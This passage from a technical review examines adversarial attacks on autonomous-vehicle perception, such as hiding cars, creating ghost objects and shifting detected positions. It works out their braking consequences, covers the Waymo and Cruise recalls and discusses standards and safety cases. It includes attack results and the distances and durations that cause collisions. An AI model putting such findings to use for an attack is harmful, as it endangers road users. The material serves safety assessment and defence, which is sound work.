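**A missed car ahead.** Suppose an attack hides a stationary car until an approaching vehicle is 15 m away. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, it still hits the car at about 35 km/h. Missing the car at 40 m has little effect if the detector finds it again by 30 m. At 30 km/h, the vehicle can stop in time even if it first detects the car at 15 m.

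How long the car stays hidden matters as well as where. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which the leading car vanished from the laser data. When it vanished for more than 0.4 seconds on the highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, because the controller treated the returning car as a new one and waited before reacting. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the vehicle came within a metre of another in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. This supports reporting the longest gap in each car's track, as Caesar and colleagues do.

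**An invented car in the lane.** The same table gives the braking that a ghost provokes. At 50 km/h, a ghost 40 m ahead calls for 2.9 m/s², which is uncomfortable but leaves time to wait for more frames. At 20 m the vehicle has to brake almost as hard as it can, and the danger is then a rear-end collision. A driver who follows at 50 km/h, reacts after one second and brakes equally hard needs a gap of 13.9 m to avoid a crash. The road posters of Wang and colleagues produced ghosts at 7 to 10 m, too close for a vehicle at 50 km/h to stop in time even for a real car.

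**A car at the wrong distance.** A car that appears too far away makes the vehicle brake too gently. If the cause is a constant disparity error, the mistake shrinks as the vehicle approaches. An error of one pixel places a car 4.6 m too far away at 40 m but only 1.1 m at 20 m. Over that distance the car seems to come 23.5 m nearer instead of 20 m, so the software overestimates the closing speed by about 17% and brakes harder. A car that appears too near seems to approach about 14% too slowly. The error doesn't correct itself when a pattern gives a car the depth of its background, and at worst it has the same effect as a missed car.

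Small errors matter most for cars in the next lane. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camouflage for a car's body that makes its detected box drift sideways as the viewing angle changes. The camouflage was rendered into recorded nuScenes scenes and tested on three multi-camera detectors. Over three frames, the box moved 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m on average. A shift of this size leaves a 1.6 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane within its own lane, since it has almost a metre to spare on either side. But the drift looks like the start of a lane change, and one set of tracking, prediction and planning software braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% of cases, and another in 62%.

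The rate of hard braking depended on how the position error grew, not only on its final size. When Ju and colleagues removed the objective that makes the shift grow steadily, the BEVDet box still ended 0.51 m away instead of 0.68 m, but the hard-braking rate fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other. This is a strong reason to report how errors change from frame to frame. The attack did not transfer well, as a camouflage made for one detector moved the boxes of another by at most 0.13 m in the last frame. The scenes were also recordings of only three frames each, so they ended before the braking vehicle would have detected the error.

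An error of a few degrees in a detected car's heading can shift its predicted path into the automated vehicle's lane. This matters if the car is in the next lane or at a junction, and hardly at all if it is parked behind a fence. If the detector reverses the heading of a car directly ahead, a simple predictor will predict that the car is driving towards the vehicle, and the likely result is unnecessary braking. Reversing the heading of an oncoming car that is about to cross the vehicle's path is more dangerous, because the predictor will predict that the car is moving away.

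Road type changes these priorities. In the probabilistic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the same rate of perception failures causes more harm on open roads than at intersections when vehicles drive fast, and more harm at intersections when they drive slowly. The study recommends improving perception first for fast open roads, then for intersections at high speed, then for intersections at low speed. This ranking comes from a model with assumed failure rates, but it shows why a single robustness score for all scenes is a poor basis for deciding where a vehicle may drive.

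### Two recalls without an attacker

A wrong expectation about another vehicle can lead to a crash. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in a shared turn lane, and the pickup partly filled the lane beside it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo describes them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and which covers 444 vehicles.

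Waymo (2024) traced the crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup it was towing, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. The mismatch was real, because the pickup pointed in a different direction from the one in which it moved. Neither the filing nor Waymo's statement reports that the detector measured the heading wrongly. The case is still relevant to testers, because a tracker would flag a car whose heading differs from its direction of travel as a possible attack, and software that rejects such boxes would reject this real pickup.

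Cruise, another robotaxi company, had a similar problem on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco. An articulated city bus pulled out in front of one of its cars, and the bus's rear section then hid the front section. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus slowed, and the car braked too late and hit it. The Robot Report gives the speed as about 10 mph (16 km/h). The recall covered 300 vehicles. The effect resembles that of a car placed too far away, since the software predicted more free road ahead than there was, but the confirmed cause is again the prediction.

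The two recall filings don't name the sensors involved. Both companies equipped their robotaxis with laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so neither crash is evidence about camera-only detectors, including stereo ones. The crashes do show that a vehicle can hit a large object that its sensors detected. A safety test therefore has to include the software that predicts movement, even if the detector's boxes are perfect.

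### What standards and rules require

The international standards and the UN rules divide these problems between them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function, such as a camera detector, can't handle a situation. Manufacturers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, estimate the risk and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so a poster designed to fool a detector is a security problem, while an ordinary picture of a car on the road surface falls under ISO 21448. Such pictures produced a ghost in up to 45% of Wang and colleagues' digital tests.

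ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. Developers state what the component must achieve, justify their training and test data, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. Both documents are voluntary, though regulators and courts may treat them as the state of the art.

UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks and is binding in countries that apply it. In the European Union, all new cars have needed approval under it since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks for each vehicle type, test its protective measures and watch for attacks after the sale. The regulation doesn't set a perturbation budget or a maximum error for a 3D box. The manufacturer must decide whether a printed patch is a relevant threat and defend that decision to the approval authority.

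UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UN working groups have since drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, under which a manufacturer would submit a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and report on its vehicles in traffic.

### What a robustness test can support in a safety case

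A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of its claims might be that a printed pattern will not cause a vehicle driving at up to 50 km/h in daylight to hit a stationary car. To support this, the manufacturer has to show how likely such patterns are, how long they can hide a car from the detector or shift its estimated position, how the vehicle behaves during that time, and whether another sensor would detect the car. A robustness test of the detector measures only how long these errors last, and only for the patterns tested.

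| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack within a stated budget | The detector fails for this input | How often such an input will occur |
| Many failed attacks, including adaptive ones | The tested methods don't find a failure | No better attack exists |
| A printed pattern filmed during a full approach | How long this pattern hides or displaces a car in these conditions | Other patterns, weather or cars |
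| Measured errors replayed in a closed loop | The vehicle copes with errors of this size and duration | The detector never makes larger or longer errors |
| A certified bound on the depth estimate | No smaller perturbation moves the estimate further | Safety against patches, unless the bound covers them |

Collision-free tests give limited evidence of safety. If a vehicle passes n independent encounters without a collision, the tester can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 3/n. For 600 scenes, this bound is 0.5%, or one collision in 200 encounters, which is far too high for a vehicle that meets thousands of cars a week. The bound also assumes that the test encounters resemble those on the road. An attacker picks the place, light and pattern that work best, so testing any number of ordinary encounters cannot put a limit on an attack's success rate.

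A robustness test is useful for setting requirements for the rest of the system. Suppose the strongest patch found in testing hides a car for up to 0.8 seconds at distances between 20 and 30 m. At 50 km/h, the vehicle using the detector travels 11 m in that time. Its designers can then require the radar or a second detector to report the car within 0.3 seconds, limit the speed where a patch could plausibly appear, or increase the distance to the car ahead. They can check each measure by replaying the 0.8-second gap in a simulator. If a later attack extends the gap to 1.5 seconds, they can use the safety case to identify which requirement no longer holds.

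The results also apply to only one version of the software. Cruise installed its correction on all vehicles two days after the bus crash, and Waymo began its update nine days after the collisions in Phoenix. Retraining a detector changes its weights and therefore the perturbations that fool it, so the manufacturer has to recompute the attacks for each new version. Testing the new version with the old perturbations would show only whether the old weaknesses remain.
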